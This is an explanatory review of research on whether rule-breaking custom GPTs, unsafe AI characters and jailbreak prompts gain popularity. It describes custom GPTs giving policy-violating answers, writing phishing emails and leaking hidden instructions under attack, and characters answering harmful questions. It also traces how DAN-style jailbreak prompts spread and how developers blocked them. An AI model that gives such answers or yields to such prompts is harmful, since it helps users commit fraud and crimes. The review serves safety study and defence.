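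The researchers had also considered deceptive questions, which disguise what they are asking for, but dropped them because human labellers could not agree on how to judge the answers. The labellers agreed well on direct questions, and the AI judge matched their labels on 39 of 40 direct question-and-answer pairs. This is a good result, but the sample is small, and even rare errors matter because a GPT failed if any of its five answers was flagged. If the judge wrongly flagged one compliant answer in 40, about 12% of fully compliant GPTs would fail. The false-alarm rate for cybersecurity GPTs must have been below one in 40, since only 7.4% of them failed.

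Overall, 459 of the 782 GPTs (58.7%) failed. The rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs and roughly two-thirds for academic ones. The overall figure depends heavily on how many GPTs of each kind the keyword search returned, so it is not an estimate for the whole store. The headline of an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, *Over Half of Custom ChatGPT Assistants Violate OpenAI Policies, Study Finds*, omits this qualification.

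### Which group had more chats?

Rodriguez and colleagues used four statistical tests to compare compliance with the number of chats shown in the store. Two of the tests use ranks. The Mann–Whitney test ranks all the GPTs by number of chats and checks whether compliant or non-compliant ones tend to rank higher. It found a difference (p = 0.0168), meaning that a gap at least this large would appear in about 1.7% of samples if the two groups were alike. Kendall's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was 0.072 (p = 0.0167). Because compliance is either pass or fail, these are almost the same test, so the second result is not independent support for the first.

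The other two tests, logistic regression (p = 0.2580) and point-biserial correlation (p = 0.2329), used the chat counts themselves and showed no significant link. This is only a weak contradiction, because most of the GPTs had fewer than 1,000 chats while a few had more than 100,000, and those few can hide a small difference among the rest.

The difference was small, with an effect size (r) of 0.085. The published figures imply that a random GPT from the more popular group would have more chats than a random one from the other group about 55% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ.

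The paper does not say outright which group was more popular. Its definition scores a compliant answer as 1 and a violation as 0, and it describes the Kendall result as a positive correlation between compliance and chats. The compliant GPTs therefore had slightly more chats if the researchers coded their data the same way, but slightly fewer if they coded a violation as 1.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that there is no substantial correlation, and suggest that the difference may come from variability in the data or outliers. Outliers seem an unlikely explanation, since a rank test uses only the order of the GPTs, and a GPT with a million chats counts the same as it would if it were barely ahead of the next one. A more serious worry is that the tests pooled all three areas.

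### What pooling could hide

Almost all the romantic GPTs failed and almost all the cybersecurity GPTs passed, so a test that pools them partly compares the audiences for the two categories. If cybersecurity GPTs have more users for reasons unrelated to the rules, compliant GPTs will look more popular overall, even if rule-breaking GPTs have more users within each category.

The invented numbers below show how far this can go. In both areas, the rule-breaking GPTs average 50% more chats than the compliant ones.

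| | Compliant GPTs | Average chats | Rule-breaking GPTs | Average chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 90 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,500 |
| Romance | 10 | 100 | 90 | 150 |
| **Both areas pooled** | 100 | 910 | 100 | 285 |

In the pooled figures, compliant GPTs appear to be more than three times as popular. Pooling could also mislead in the opposite direction, so the real study's weak result could hide a link in either direction. The researchers report no tests within individual areas. A test within the romantic area would have told us little, because only 2% of its GPTs were compliant. The academic area, where about a third complied, would be the best one to test.

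The paper gives some examples of what was popular within each area. Among the romantic GPTs that failed, those that coach people on sex and relationships typically had between 10,000 and 25,000 chats, while those that play a romantic partner had around 1,000. The virtual partners break OpenAI's rule much more plainly, so within this area the more blatant violation drew fewer people. That might only mean that more people want dating advice than a virtual partner, or that people who want a virtual partner use a character platform instead.

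Eight of the ten most popular GPTs that failed were academic. The most popular was AskYourPDF Research Assistant, with over a million chats. It is designed to find scientific articles and answer questions about PDF files, but it also wrote a complete essay when the researchers asked for one to submit as a university assignment. It seems unlikely that many users chose it for that, since ChatGPT will write an essay too.

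### How much the configuration adds

To find out how many of the violations came from the base model, Rodriguez and colleagues put the same questions to ordinary ChatGPT. They managed to repeat 688 of the 782 sets of questions on both GPT-4 and GPT-4o, two of the models that GPTs ran on at the time. The verdict was the same as for the custom GPT in 93.02% of cases with GPT-4 and 92.73% with GPT-4o. These are the results for GPT-4:

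| | GPT-4 passes | GPT-4 fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Custom GPT passes** | 292 | 14 |
| **Custom GPT fails** | 34 | 348 |

The custom GPTs failed on 382 sets of questions (55.5%) and GPT-4 failed on 362 (52.6%). Some of the disagreements are probably noise, because a model can answer the same question differently on different days. But noise alone would tend to produce about equal numbers of disagreements in each direction, and a split as uneven as 34 to 14 would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. Configuration therefore seems to make a GPT a little more likely to break a rule, at least in these three areas.

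A pass-or-fail verdict misses differences of degree. Both ChatGPT and a romantic GPT may fail for agreeing to play someone's girlfriend, but the romantic GPTs were often more affectionate. One, called "Candy - Flirty AI Girlfriend", also gave the researchers a link to more AI girlfriends elsewhere, which the base models did not. Applying the romance rule to plain ChatGPT is also odd, since the rule prohibits GPTs *dedicated* to companionship and ChatGPT is a general-purpose assistant.

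Most of the GPTs that failed were no more permissive than the model they were built on, so users had no reason to prefer them for their permissiveness. Only 34 of the 688, about 5%, failed where GPT-4 passed. To learn whether people prefer GPTs that loosen ChatGPT's limits, we would want to compare how many chats those 34 and similar GPTs had. The paper doesn't report this, and with so few GPTs, only a large difference would show up.

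### GPTs that advertise what they are for

A GPT can attract users by breaking rules only if people can tell that it does. Shen and colleagues classed 2,051 of the 755,297 GPTs in the 2024 data (about 0.27%) as misuse based on their public listings, so these GPTs are a useful second case.

The researchers picked out the misused GPTs in two stages. First, an AI model scored how likely each listing was to fall under each forbidden scenario, and the researchers averaged the scores from three runs. Two of the researchers then read the 3,166 GPTs that scored above a threshold and kept those that both considered misused. This method misses any GPT that hides its purpose, and it also misses some that are open about it. On a labelled test set, the threshold caught 83% of the GPTs that people had judged to be misused.

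Misused GPTs had fewer reviews and lower ratings on average than ordinary ones. This is weak evidence that users don't favour them, because the averages for ordinary GPTs include the store's biggest hits, which may have thousands of reviews each, and so are a poor guide to a typical GPT. Among misused GPTs, 68.06% had no reviews, while Zhao and colleagues found no ratings on 90.78% of all GPTs in early 2024. The two figures were collected in different months and by different methods, so they are only loosely comparable, but it is possible that a typical misused GPT gets more attention than a typical ordinary one.

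A GPT's average rating is a poor guide to how much people use it. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) examined GPTs with more than ten ratings among the 1,000 most-used in each of the store's eight categories. The rank correlation between number of chats and average rating ranged from −0.153 to 0.071 across categories, so people used poorly rated GPTs about as much as highly rated ones. The number of ratings correlated much more strongly with chats, at 0.330 to 0.706.

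A low rating could mean that a GPT was not permissive enough. Shen and colleagues tested 1,314 misused GPTs with the GPTs' own example questions and found that many did not deliver what they advertised. GPTs in the fraud scenario that used no extra tools answered only 58.75% of the questions. Users who get a refusal may well leave a bad rating. GPTs in the pornography and privacy violation scenarios had the lowest average ratings, at 3.66 and 3.86 out of 5, and the researchers suggest that OpenAI's safeguards may have been stricter there.

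### One GPT with 300,000 interactions

The most popular misused GPT, whose name began with "Undetectable AI", rewrote machine-generated text to evade AI detectors. It had 300,000 interactions and ranked 18th worldwide in the store's Writing category. So a GPT could rank highly while openly advertising a purpose the researchers classed as misuse.

It also distorts every average that includes it. Misused GPTs averaged 361 interactions each, which implies about 740,000 in total, and this one GPT accounts for about 40% of them. Without it, the average falls to about 215.

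The paper is inconsistent about where this use belongs. The text gives pornography GPTs the highest average, at 521 interactions, and seems to place the 300,000-interaction GPT among them. The results table gives fraud a higher average, 578. The GPT must belong under fraud, in line with the table, because 174 pornography GPTs averaging 521 interactions would have had only about 91,000 in total. Fraud, with 544 GPTs and about 314,000 interactions, is the only scenario with a total large enough to include it. Fraud also fits the GPT's subject, since the most distinctive words in the fraud listings include "undetectable", "bypass" and "ai detection".

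If so, a single GPT accounted for about 95% of all use of fraud GPTs, and the other 543 had about 27 interactions each. Mass production may partly explain the low figure. In a four-hour span on January 11, 2024, the day after the store opened, one builder published 97 GPTs for getting past AI detectors. People clearly wanted this service, but nearly all the GPTs that offered it attracted few users.

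Neutral drift can produce this kind of skew, so neither the one hit nor the hundreds of failures shows whether the store favoured or penalised rule-breaking. A fairer test would compare GPTs for defeating AI detectors with ordinary rewriting GPTs published in the same weeks, and check how many of each reached, say, 10,000 interactions. Shen and colleagues don't report such a comparison. OpenAI's removals would also complicate it, because a GPT removed early has no time to become popular.

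### Easy to manipulate is a different trait

The largest study comparing GPTs' behaviour by popularity is *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, by Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025). They drew a random sample of 14,904 GPTs from an existing dataset, updated its figures in February 2025, and tried seven kinds of attack, including attempts to extract a GPT's hidden instructions and to make it write a phishing email or malicious code. Their category counts add up to about 4,650 GPTs, so the tests seem to have covered fewer than a third of the sample.

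To measure popularity, the researchers combined five figures from each listing: number of conversations, number of reviews, total stars, average rating and creation time, which had almost no weight. They then ranked the GPTs within each store category and divided them into a top 35%, a middle 30% and a bottom 35%. Ranking within categories largely avoids the pooling problem of the 782-GPT study.

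They conclude that less popular and middle-ranked GPTs are generally more vulnerable, but the differences they report are mostly small. The share of vulnerable GPTs ranged from 1.87% to 98.19% in the bottom tier, depending on the attack and category, and from 0.63% to 99.25% in the top tier. More than 90% of GPTs wrote the phishing email at every level of popularity, and 91.30% of bottom-tier programming GPTs produced malicious code, compared with 88.28% of all programming GPTs. So many GPTs failed these two tests that the tests can't separate popular GPTs from obscure ones very well. Some gaps were wider. One attack worked on 74% of the lowest-ranked GPTs in the store's "Other" category, compared with 53.50% of all those tested, and on 68.90% of bottom-tier writing GPTs, compared with 59.57% of all writing GPTs.

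The study also measures something different from rule-breaking. Ogundoyin and colleagues distinguish exploitable GPTs, which have weak defences, from malicious GPTs, which are designed for a harmful purpose. They then use the two words interchangeably, on the grounds that both kinds can serve unethical ends. But the distinction is essential to a question about popularity. A recipe GPT that a determined user can trick into writing a phishing email is exploitable, but that weakness can't have attracted the people who came for recipes. A virtual girlfriend breaks the store's rules in a way every user notices, but may still refuse to write a phishing email.

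Popular GPTs may also resist attacks for reasons unrelated to users' tastes. For example, the builder of a successful GPT has more to lose if somebody copies its instructions, and so has more reason to protect them. That would make popular GPTs slightly less vulnerable to one of the seven attacks, but no stricter about what they help users do.

The study also appears to conflict with the finding that configurations add little to the base model. None of the eight OpenAI models tested wrote the phishing email, while 91.22% of custom GPTs did. But the paper gives only one result per model for each attack, and the eight may not include the model the custom GPTs ran on. When the researchers asked the 114 GPTs that had failed every test which model they ran on, 81 answered GPT-4-turbo, which was not among the eight. The other 33 answered GPT-4, which had refused to write the email in the study.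 This could mean that configuration considerably weakens some refusals, particularly for requests that the base model is trained hard to refuse, or that the GPTs misidentified their base model, as language models often do.

### Can the chat counts be trusted?

All these comparisons rely on public counts that builders have an incentive to inflate. Su and colleagues describe builders who used automation software to send messages to their own GPTs, and groups whose members visited each other's GPTs to push them up the rankings. They found two suspected cases of manipulation in their sample of 1,000 GPTs, which were selected because they could analyse data, run code or handle files. A GPT called "Scientific Calculator" jumped from 0 to 25,000 conversations on March 15, 2024, but gained fewer than 50 reviews.

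Su and colleagues treat such a jump as a sign of scripts or bots, though a delay in updating the displayed count might look the same. They also found eight GPTs in the sample whose services broke OpenAI's policies, including two virtual girlfriends and two gambling GPTs. "Scientific Calculator" was not among the eight. If compliant and rule-breaking builders inflate their counts equally often, manipulation only adds noise and makes a real link between rule-breaking and popularity harder to detect. Manipulation would create a false link if one group inflated its counts more often, but two suspected cases are too few to tell whether one does.

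## Are the most popular AI characters less safe than the rest?

On character platforms, the most popular characters seem somewhat less safe than others. When Wei and colleagues tested 16 platforms, the popular characters gave more unsafe answers on 13 of them, and the gap was statistically significant on eight. But the largest gaps were about ten percentage points, much smaller than the differences between platforms. The study also does not show that users choose these characters because they are permissive.

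### Testing 3,200 characters

Wei and colleagues presented their results at NDSS, a computer security conference, in February 2026. They picked the 100 most popular characters and 100 others on each platform, for a total of 3,200. They split their 5,000 test questions at random into 100 lists of 50 and gave one list to each popular character, then reshuffled the questions and did the same for the other group. Each group of 100 therefore answered the same 5,000 questions.

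Wei and colleagues opened a new chat for every question and asked it twice in a row, because some platforms cut answers short and some characters begin with a fixed reply. An AI judge rated the two answers together. The researchers checked the judge by labelling 500 answers themselves, and its ratings matched theirs on 85.2%. About 15% of the answers it rated unsafe were safe in their view, and it missed about 12% of the ones they considered unsafe. These errors largely cancel out in an overall average, but they could distort the comparison between the two groups if popular characters are more menacing and the judge sometimes rates harmless answers as unsafe because of a menacing tone.

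On average, characters gave unsafe answers to 65.1% of the questions, compared with 17.7% for ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The questions came from the harder, "attack-enhanced" part of the benchmark, so 65.1% does not estimate how often ordinary chats turn unsafe. The platforms did worst on security threats, manipulation and illegal activities, with median unsafe-answer rates of around 80%. Characters that should not produce adult content failed 46% of the questions about it. Characters also seldom refused outright, and on most platforms refusals made up a smaller share of safe answers than for the general-purpose models, although JanitorAI's share was fairly high at 28%.

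### Thirteen platforms out of sixteen

The table groups the platforms by how strong the evidence is that popular characters differ from the rest in safety. On all eight platforms with a significant difference, the popular characters were less safe.

| Evidence of a gap | Platforms |
|---|---|
| Very strong (p < 0.001) | Character.AI, JanitorAI, Joyland, CraveU AI, Botify AI |
| Strong (p < 0.01) | Chub AI |
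| Moderate (p < 0.05) | CrushOn.AI, GirlfriendGPT |
| Not significant | SpicyChat, PolyBuzz, LoveScape, TalkieAI, NSFWLover, Dream Companion, rprp.ai, Dopple.ai |

If popularity had nothing to do with safety, popular characters would score worse on 13 or more of 16 platforms only about 1% of the time. That calculation assumes the platforms are independent, which they may not be, since creators can post the same character on several sites and some sites may run similar models. But the individual platform results also suggest a real gap. If there were none, about one of the 16 platforms would show a statistically significant difference at the usual 5% level by chance, and eight did. Neutral drift is therefore a poor explanation.

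A gap of 0.1 in the unsafety score means five more unsafe answers for every 50 questions. A single character's score is imprecise, because a character that answers unsafely 65% of the time could easily score anywhere from 52% to 78% on 50 questions. Averages over 100 characters are much more precise, but a gap of two or three percentage points would probably still go undetected. Some of the eight platforms without a significant result may have a gap that small.

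Small gaps can matter when a few characters get most of the use. In Lee and Joseph's Character.AI data, 1.6% of characters drew over 80% of interactions. If those characters all scored 0.1 higher than the rest, the average weighted by use would be about eight percentage points above the site's unweighted average. This is an upper estimate, because Wei and colleagues tested only 100 popular characters per platform, and the gap may be smaller further down the ranking.

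Wei and colleagues suggest that strict safety measures could make popular characters less appealing, which would give platforms less reason to adopt the measures. That may be true, but only if users like these characters for their unsafe answers or for something else that strict measures would remove. The safety gap between popular characters and the rest could exist even if users like them for neither reason.

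### Popular compared with what?

Wei and colleagues drew the comparison characters at random from each site's default listing, the list users see when they arrive, and left out any that were already in the popular group. This was not a random sample of the whole site, because the listing reflects the site's own ordering. If that ordering favours well-used characters, the study compared very popular characters with fairly popular ones, and the gap with obscure characters could be larger. If a platform fills its front page with tame characters to make a good first impression, the gap with the rest of the site could be smaller or even disappear.

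How the researchers chose the popular characters also complicates the comparison. Character.AI and Dopple.ai offer no way to sort all characters by use, so the researchers took characters from the list that each site labels "popular". For TalkieAI, they collected over 10,000 characters from the default listing and kept the 100 with the most messages. They also aimed for about 50 male and 50 female characters, because most platforms filter their listings by gender. This gender balancing probably had little effect on the results, because male and female characters had almost the same unsafety scores.

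Age is a more serious problem, because older characters have had longer to collect chats. If a platform had looser rules in its early days, its old characters could be both more popular and more permissive, even if users never cared about permissiveness. Wei and colleagues do not list creation date among the details they collected for each character.

The tests also covered only the start of a conversation. *Persistent Personas?* (2025) found that models given a persona answered more harmful questions than plain models at first, but moved back towards the plain models' behaviour as the conversation went on. If the characters on these platforms do the same, a test that starts a new chat for every question overstates how unsafe they are to someone who talks with them for hours. It's hard to say whether this shift would widen or narrow the gap between popular characters and the rest.

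### Platforms differ more than characters do

The design compares popular characters with others on the same platform, which is an important strength. These characters mostly share a base model and filters, so differences in either are unlikely to explain the gap.

They probably do explain much of the difference between sites. The average unsafety score ranged from just under 0.39 on LoveScape to 0.8 on Joyland, a difference about four times the biggest gap between popular and other characters. Even LoveScape did worse than all ten general-purpose models, which scored below 0.25. Someone who wants a safer conversation would therefore gain far more by changing platform than by avoiding the popular characters.

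Across the 16 platforms, there was almost no correlation between visits and unsafety (the rank correlation is about −0.08). Character.AI had over 100 million monthly visits and the third-lowest unsafety score, while Joyland had 6.4 million and the highest score. If users chose platforms only for having the fewest limits, the correlation should be positive. But people also choose a platform for its price, its reputation or the characters they already know, and 16 platforms are too few to rule out a weak preference for fewer limits.

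### Villains, enemies and adult characters

To find out which characters were least safe, Wei and colleagues had an AI model label each one's personality, occupation and relationship to the user, based on its tags, description and opening scene. They then subtracted the platform's average from each character's score so that, for example, villains on strict and loose platforms could be compared fairly.

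Villains, members of criminal groups, sex workers and creators of adult content all averaged more than 0.15 above the mean for their platforms. Cruel, vain and corrupt characters were about 0.13 above it, while humble, optimistic and diplomatic ones were about 0.10 below. The gap between these last two groups is more than twice the largest popularity gap. A character's relationship to the user mattered less. Enemies were 0.082 above the mean and friends were 0.042 below.

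Overweight characters scored 0.048 above average, but it's hard to believe that a character's weight makes a model more willing to explain fraud. Wei and colleagues suggest that creators tend to combine certain looks with certain personalities. The same caution applies to popularity, because a permissive character can rank highly for reasons other than its permissiveness.

On all nine platforms that label some characters as adult, those characters were less safe than the others, and the difference was significant on five. Sexual content did not count as unsafe, so the adult characters must have given more unsafe answers on other subjects. Wei and colleagues think that optimising a character or a model for adult content may weaken its limits elsewhere.

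The pattern across platforms doesn't fit very well with the idea that popular characters are less safe because more of them are adult. Character.AI allows no explicit characters, while Joyland and Botify AI treat all of theirs as adult, so the label can't separate popular characters from others on these three sites. All three still had very strong evidence of a safety gap. Among the nine platforms that label some characters as adult, only CraveU AI and JanitorAI had significant results for both popularity and the adult label.

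### What people choose on Character.AI

Wei and colleagues don't report whether the popular group contained more villains. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (Kieserman, Mai and colleagues, 2026) helps answer that question for Character.AI. The researchers collected the texts that creators had written for 5.76 million characters between April and August 2025. They compared 1,468 of the most popular characters in English with 1,000 drawn at random from the whole collection, a better comparison group than a default listing. The popular group combined the top 1,000 by messages and the top 1,000 by upvotes. Its median character had about 28.8 million interactions, compared with 796 for the random group.

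| Share of characters | Popular | Random |
|---|---|---|
| Violent or abusive | 22% | 12% |
| Power imbalance with the user | 26% | 16% |
| Unhealthy attachment | 18% | 9% |
| Organised crime | 8% | 3% |
| Intimate relationship | 63% | 51% |
| School setting | 20% | 14% |
| From an existing film, game, series or other fandom | 39% | 57% |

A difference such as 22% against 12% is too large to be chance in samples of this size. Famous villains alone don't explain the popular characters' dark themes, since popular characters came from existing fandoms less often than random ones did. Much of the content follows the conventions of romance novels, where a dangerous man is tender only with the heroine. One popular character, "Mafia Boss Fling", had 133.8 million interactions.

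These categories are broad, however. Kieserman and colleagues counted a character as violent if its text included insults, a slap or a promise to kill for the user, and they note that the language was not overly graphic. They read only what creators had written, not what the characters said in conversation. A character written as a shy classmate may agree to explain money laundering when one written as a jealous mafia boss refuses.

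By a rough estimate from the two studies combined, users' taste for dark characters probably accounts for only part of the largest popularity gaps, which were about 0.1. If violent characters score 0.15 above average, as villains do, ten more of them in every hundred would raise the popular group's average by 0.015. If characters with a power imbalance or an unhealthy attachment scored just as high and none of the categories overlapped, the three themes together would raise it by a little over 0.04.

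The rest could come from a preference for permissive answers, from age, or from the quality of the writing. A detailed and forceful persona may keep the model in character when asked a dangerous question, while a one-line description may let it go back to answering like an ordinary assistant. Popularity was among the more important inputs to Wei and colleagues' classifier for predicting unsafe characters, even though the classifier also had the labelled traits, which weakly suggests that those traits don't fully explain which characters are unsafe.

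Kieserman and colleagues also read 2,078 posts from Reddit forums about Character.AI. Users complained about too little sexual content far more often than about too much, and many blamed the company's filters for making characters dull, so at least some users want fewer limits. But people who post on these forums may be keener or more annoyed than most users, and wanting romance without interruptions is different from wanting help with a crime.

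### Mostly harmless stories

Lee and Joseph give a milder picture of the same site, concluding that most of Character.AI appears to be "relatively benign fanfiction". They analysed the greetings of 2.1 million English-language characters from their 2024–25 collection. The share of characters from a known fandom ranged from about a quarter on a cautious estimate to more than half on a generous one. Other common themes included school crushes, arranged marriages, inattentive boyfriends and therapists. Two annotators who did not know the purpose of the task judged the user to be less powerful than the other characters in 42.8% of greetings and more powerful in 16.8%.

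This is compatible with the high unsafety scores, because a greeting sets the scene of a story and is a poor guide to how the model would answer a question about fraud. But it suggests that most creators don't set out to build something dangerous.

The ten most-used characters in Lee and Joseph's data are varied. Sukuna, a villain from the anime series *Jujutsu Kaisen* whose greeting orders the user to bow down, ranks second with 333 million chats. "Alice the Bully" has 259 million chats, and a character called "Psychologist" has 197 million.

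The choice of characters can therefore change how safe a whole platform appears. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) describes a test of Character.AI with two neutral companions. The researchers avoided openly toxic characters, including Alice the Bully, because these could inflate the rate of harmful answers. This suits a comparison with Replika, which gives each user a single companion, but it leaves out a kind of character that a great many people use.

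### Can a good villain be safe?

Wei and colleagues accept that fiction needs bad characters. Users who pick a criminal character probably expect insults and threats, but the researchers are concerned when the character also gives usable real-world advice on fraud or other crimes.

Some experiments suggest a trade-off between playing villains well and answering safely. In *The Rise of Darkness*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, on role-play dialogue and varied the share spoken by villains from 0% to 50%. As the share rose, the model matched characters' knowledge and style better but did worse on tests of offensiveness and bias. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) reports that safety training makes models less convincing as villains. A platform that wants convincing villains therefore has a reason to choose a more permissive model, which then runs its gentle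 characters too.

The conflict between safety and role-play quality may not be fixed. Tang and colleagues found that villains were most likely to give unsafe answers when the user's question fitted the character's story, as when someone asks the Joker about bombs. They trained a model to put more weight on safety in those cases, and its safety scores improved with very little loss in role-play quality. However, their safety tests were multiple-choice questions, which are very different from a conversation with a determined user.

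If danger depends on the match between question and character, Wei and colleagues may have underestimated how unsafe villains are in practice, whether popular or obscure. They assigned questions at random, so a question about money laundering was as likely to go to a schoolteacher as to a crime boss, but real users probably ask the crime boss.

### Personas that are harmful by design

A small share of characters have an openly stated harmful purpose. Graphika, which analyses online networks, searched for them by keyword on Character.AI, SpicyChat, Chub AI, CrushOn.AI and JanitorAI, and counted those active at the end of January 2025. Its report *Character Flaws* describes more than 10,000 personas that sexualised minors, nearly all on Chub AI. It also describes personas that encouraged eating disorders or self-harm, but doesn't give a total.

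Violent extremist characters were much rarer. Graphika found at most 50 on any of the five platforms, well under 1% of the tens or hundreds of thousands of characters there. All of these counts are minimums, because a keyword search misses personas whose creators disguise the subject.

Graphika did not compare the popularity of these personas with that of ordinary ones. Its three examples of eating-disorder personas on Character.AI had between about 3,000 and 15,000 chats. That is far more than the median of 373 in Lee and Joseph's data, but far less than the hundreds of millions for the site's biggest characters. Graphika picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so we can't tell from them how popular such personas usually are. But personas with so few chats would not be among the most popular characters, so they are unlikely to explain why the most popular characters scored worse.

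## What do votes and sharing select for on jailbreak sites?

Votes on jailbreak sites favour prompts that get past a model's refusals, so popularity is tied more directly to permissiveness there than in the GPT Store or on character platforms. But popularity also brings a prompt to the attention of the model's developer, who can update the model to resist it. The evidence doesn't show prompts becoming steadily more powerful. In data from 2023, widely copied prompts worked slightly better than rare ones until OpenAI updated its model, and slightly worse afterwards.

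### Users and developers pull in opposite directions

Someone who copies a jailbreak prompt finds out within minutes whether it works and can vote accordingly. Others can then repost it unchanged or with a line changed. Prompts that work should therefore get more votes and copies. On other sites, the link between permissiveness and success is much less certain.

Developers also influence which prompts keep working. When OpenAI trains a model to resist a known prompt, the prompt stays on the site with its old votes but no longer works as it did when people voted for it. The most permissive prompt in March can be among the least permissive in November, even if nobody has edited it. Its vote count is then out of date because it still includes votes from people who tried the prompt on an older model.

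### JailbreakChat in 2023

The most detailed record of this kind of voting comes from JailbreakChat, a website that listed only jailbreak prompts. The site briefly vetted each submitted prompt, and logged-in users upvoted the ones that worked and downvoted the ones that failed. The page ranked prompts by net votes (upvotes minus downvotes). In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the history from 188 Internet Archive snapshots saved between February 26 and December 27, 2023. They followed 76 prompts, leaving out any that needed several messages or had no slot for the user's own request.

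The paper charts the daily shares of use of five representative prompts, and the most used ones change over the year. However, these shares are simulated from votes, not observed. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten prompts at random. About half the draws imitated novices, who favour prompts with many net votes, and the rest imitated experienced users, who favour prompts gaining votes quickly.

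The rule for experienced users makes the most-used prompts change faster than the vote totals do. Suppose a site has only two prompts: an older one with 1,000 net votes that has stopped gaining any, and a newer one with 100 that gains ten a day. The simulated novices choose the newer prompt 9% of the time and the simulated experts always choose it, so it gets about 55% of the day's use despite having far fewer votes. Real users may behave like this, but we can't tell from the votes alone.

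It is also unclear how many new prompts the site gained after the spring. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 79 prompts from JailbreakChat for *Do Anything Now*, a separate study from *GPTRACKER*, and report that the site stopped updating after May 2023. Piet and colleagues write that their 76 prompts first appeared at various points throughout the year. The accounts may conflict partly because Piet and colleagues' simulation treats the day a prompt received the most net votes as the day it appeared. If the site did stop adding prompts in May, the later changes in which prompt led show users moving between existing prompts, with few new ones to choose from.

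### How quickly did the prompts change?

Piet and colleagues also measured how fast a jailbreak detector went out of date. They trained a small language model on the first month of data to tell jailbreak prompts from ordinary requests, then left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. That is a serious decline for a company that screens millions of messages, but the detector still recognised about 94% of jailbreaks at the end, so most later jailbreaks must have resembled those from the first month.

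The researchers conclude that the prompts changed gradually, and a second experiment supports this. They let another copy of the detector retrain itself every week on its own guesses, with no new human labels, and it caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period. This can only work if each week's prompts are similar enough to the previous week's for the guesses to be right. But when they tested the detector on two automated attack methods unlike anything in its training data, it caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that had produced harmful answers.

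The 5.5% figure may somewhat understate how fast the prompts changed. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks in the data reused one of the same 76 JailbreakChat prompts, each time with a different harmful request. Many of the late examples were therefore early prompts with new requests, which a detector trained in the first month would easily catch. Most of the other jailbreaks came from the collection of Shen and colleagues. The detector also classifies prompts by their wording, so its misses show how unfamiliar the prompts had become, and an unfamiliar prompt may be no more permissive than an old one.

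### From Reddit and Discord to the prompt websites

Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 and grouped them into 131 families by similarity of wording. Prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or the chat service Discord and reached prompt-sharing websites last, 23 days later on average. The first DAN prompt in the data appeared on a Reddit forum on January 8, 2023, and variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later. Towards the end of 2023, however, two of the newest large families appeared only on FlowGPT, one of the prompt-sharing websites.

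This delay makes a website's votes harder to interpret as judgments of its prompts. A prompt might already have been well known elsewhere for three weeks before it reached the site, and some voters would have recognized it by name.

About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts. These small families lasted 42 days on average and involved two accounts, while the larger ones lasted 208 days and involved 24. Shen and colleagues suggest that people spread and adapt prompts that prove effective, while prompts that don't catch on soon disappear. That is probably part of the explanation, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. A family's lifetime runs from its first post to its last, so families with more posts tend to last longer even if every prompt is equally good. If people posted prompts at random times over 300 days, a family of three would span about 150 days and a family of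 30 about 280. The small families' 42 days is well below that, so their posts did come in short bursts.

Some authors asked others not to repost their prompts publicly, because popularity can alert the developer and make a prompt stop working sooner. Public votes therefore provide little information about the prompts whose authors most wanted to keep them working.

### What OpenAI's update did to popular prompts

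Shen and colleagues tested 55 prompts from the 11 largest families and 129 from the rest on three versions of GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Their questions covered 13 kinds of request that OpenAI's policy prohibited, from malware to legal advice. The table shows the share of questions that the model answered.

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak prompt | Prompts from large families | Other prompts |
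|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 64.4% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 61.4% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 16.2% |

In March, the widely copied prompts were only slightly more effective on average, but about 67% of them succeeded more than 80% of the time, compared with 39% of the others. This is consistent with people tending to copy prompts that worked, though many effective prompts were not widely copied.

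The order reversed in the November version. Prompts from large families kept about 15% of their March success rate, and other prompts kept about 25%. Three of the rarer prompts still worked more than 80% of the time, while the best of the widely copied ones worked 47.7% of the time. The gap is modest and rests on only 11 large families, so it could be partly luck. But it fits the idea that developers find and block the best-known prompts first.

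By then, the prompts also reduced the chance of getting an answer, on average. GPT-3.5 answered about 42% of forbidden questions when asked plainly, but about 10% when the researchers added a widely copied jailbreak prompt. The model also refused to do a simple sum when the request was combined with prompts that had stopped working. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard against jailbreak attempts.

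This second selector was slow in 2023. The June version made almost no difference, so users had months to vote for prompts and copy them before the fix arrived. Five prompts succeeded about 95% of the time on the March versions of both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the oldest of them had been online for more than 240 days.

### Did users' attempts keep escalating?

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) looked in real conversations for signs of an arms race between users and developers, in which each fix should lead to a more elaborate prompt. The researchers analysed a sample of 103,981 conversations from six public datasets containing 2.2 million in total. The datasets include chats from general users and from hacking contests at the DEF CON security conference.

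Creo and colleagues measured complexity in a dozen ways, such as length, variety of vocabulary, readability and how far a computer can compress the text. Jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations. The largest difference was in length. A message from a successful jailbreak would be longer than one from an ordinary conversation about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. They conclude that the limits of human ingenuity set a practical ceiling on jailbreaks, and that defences can improve faster than users do.

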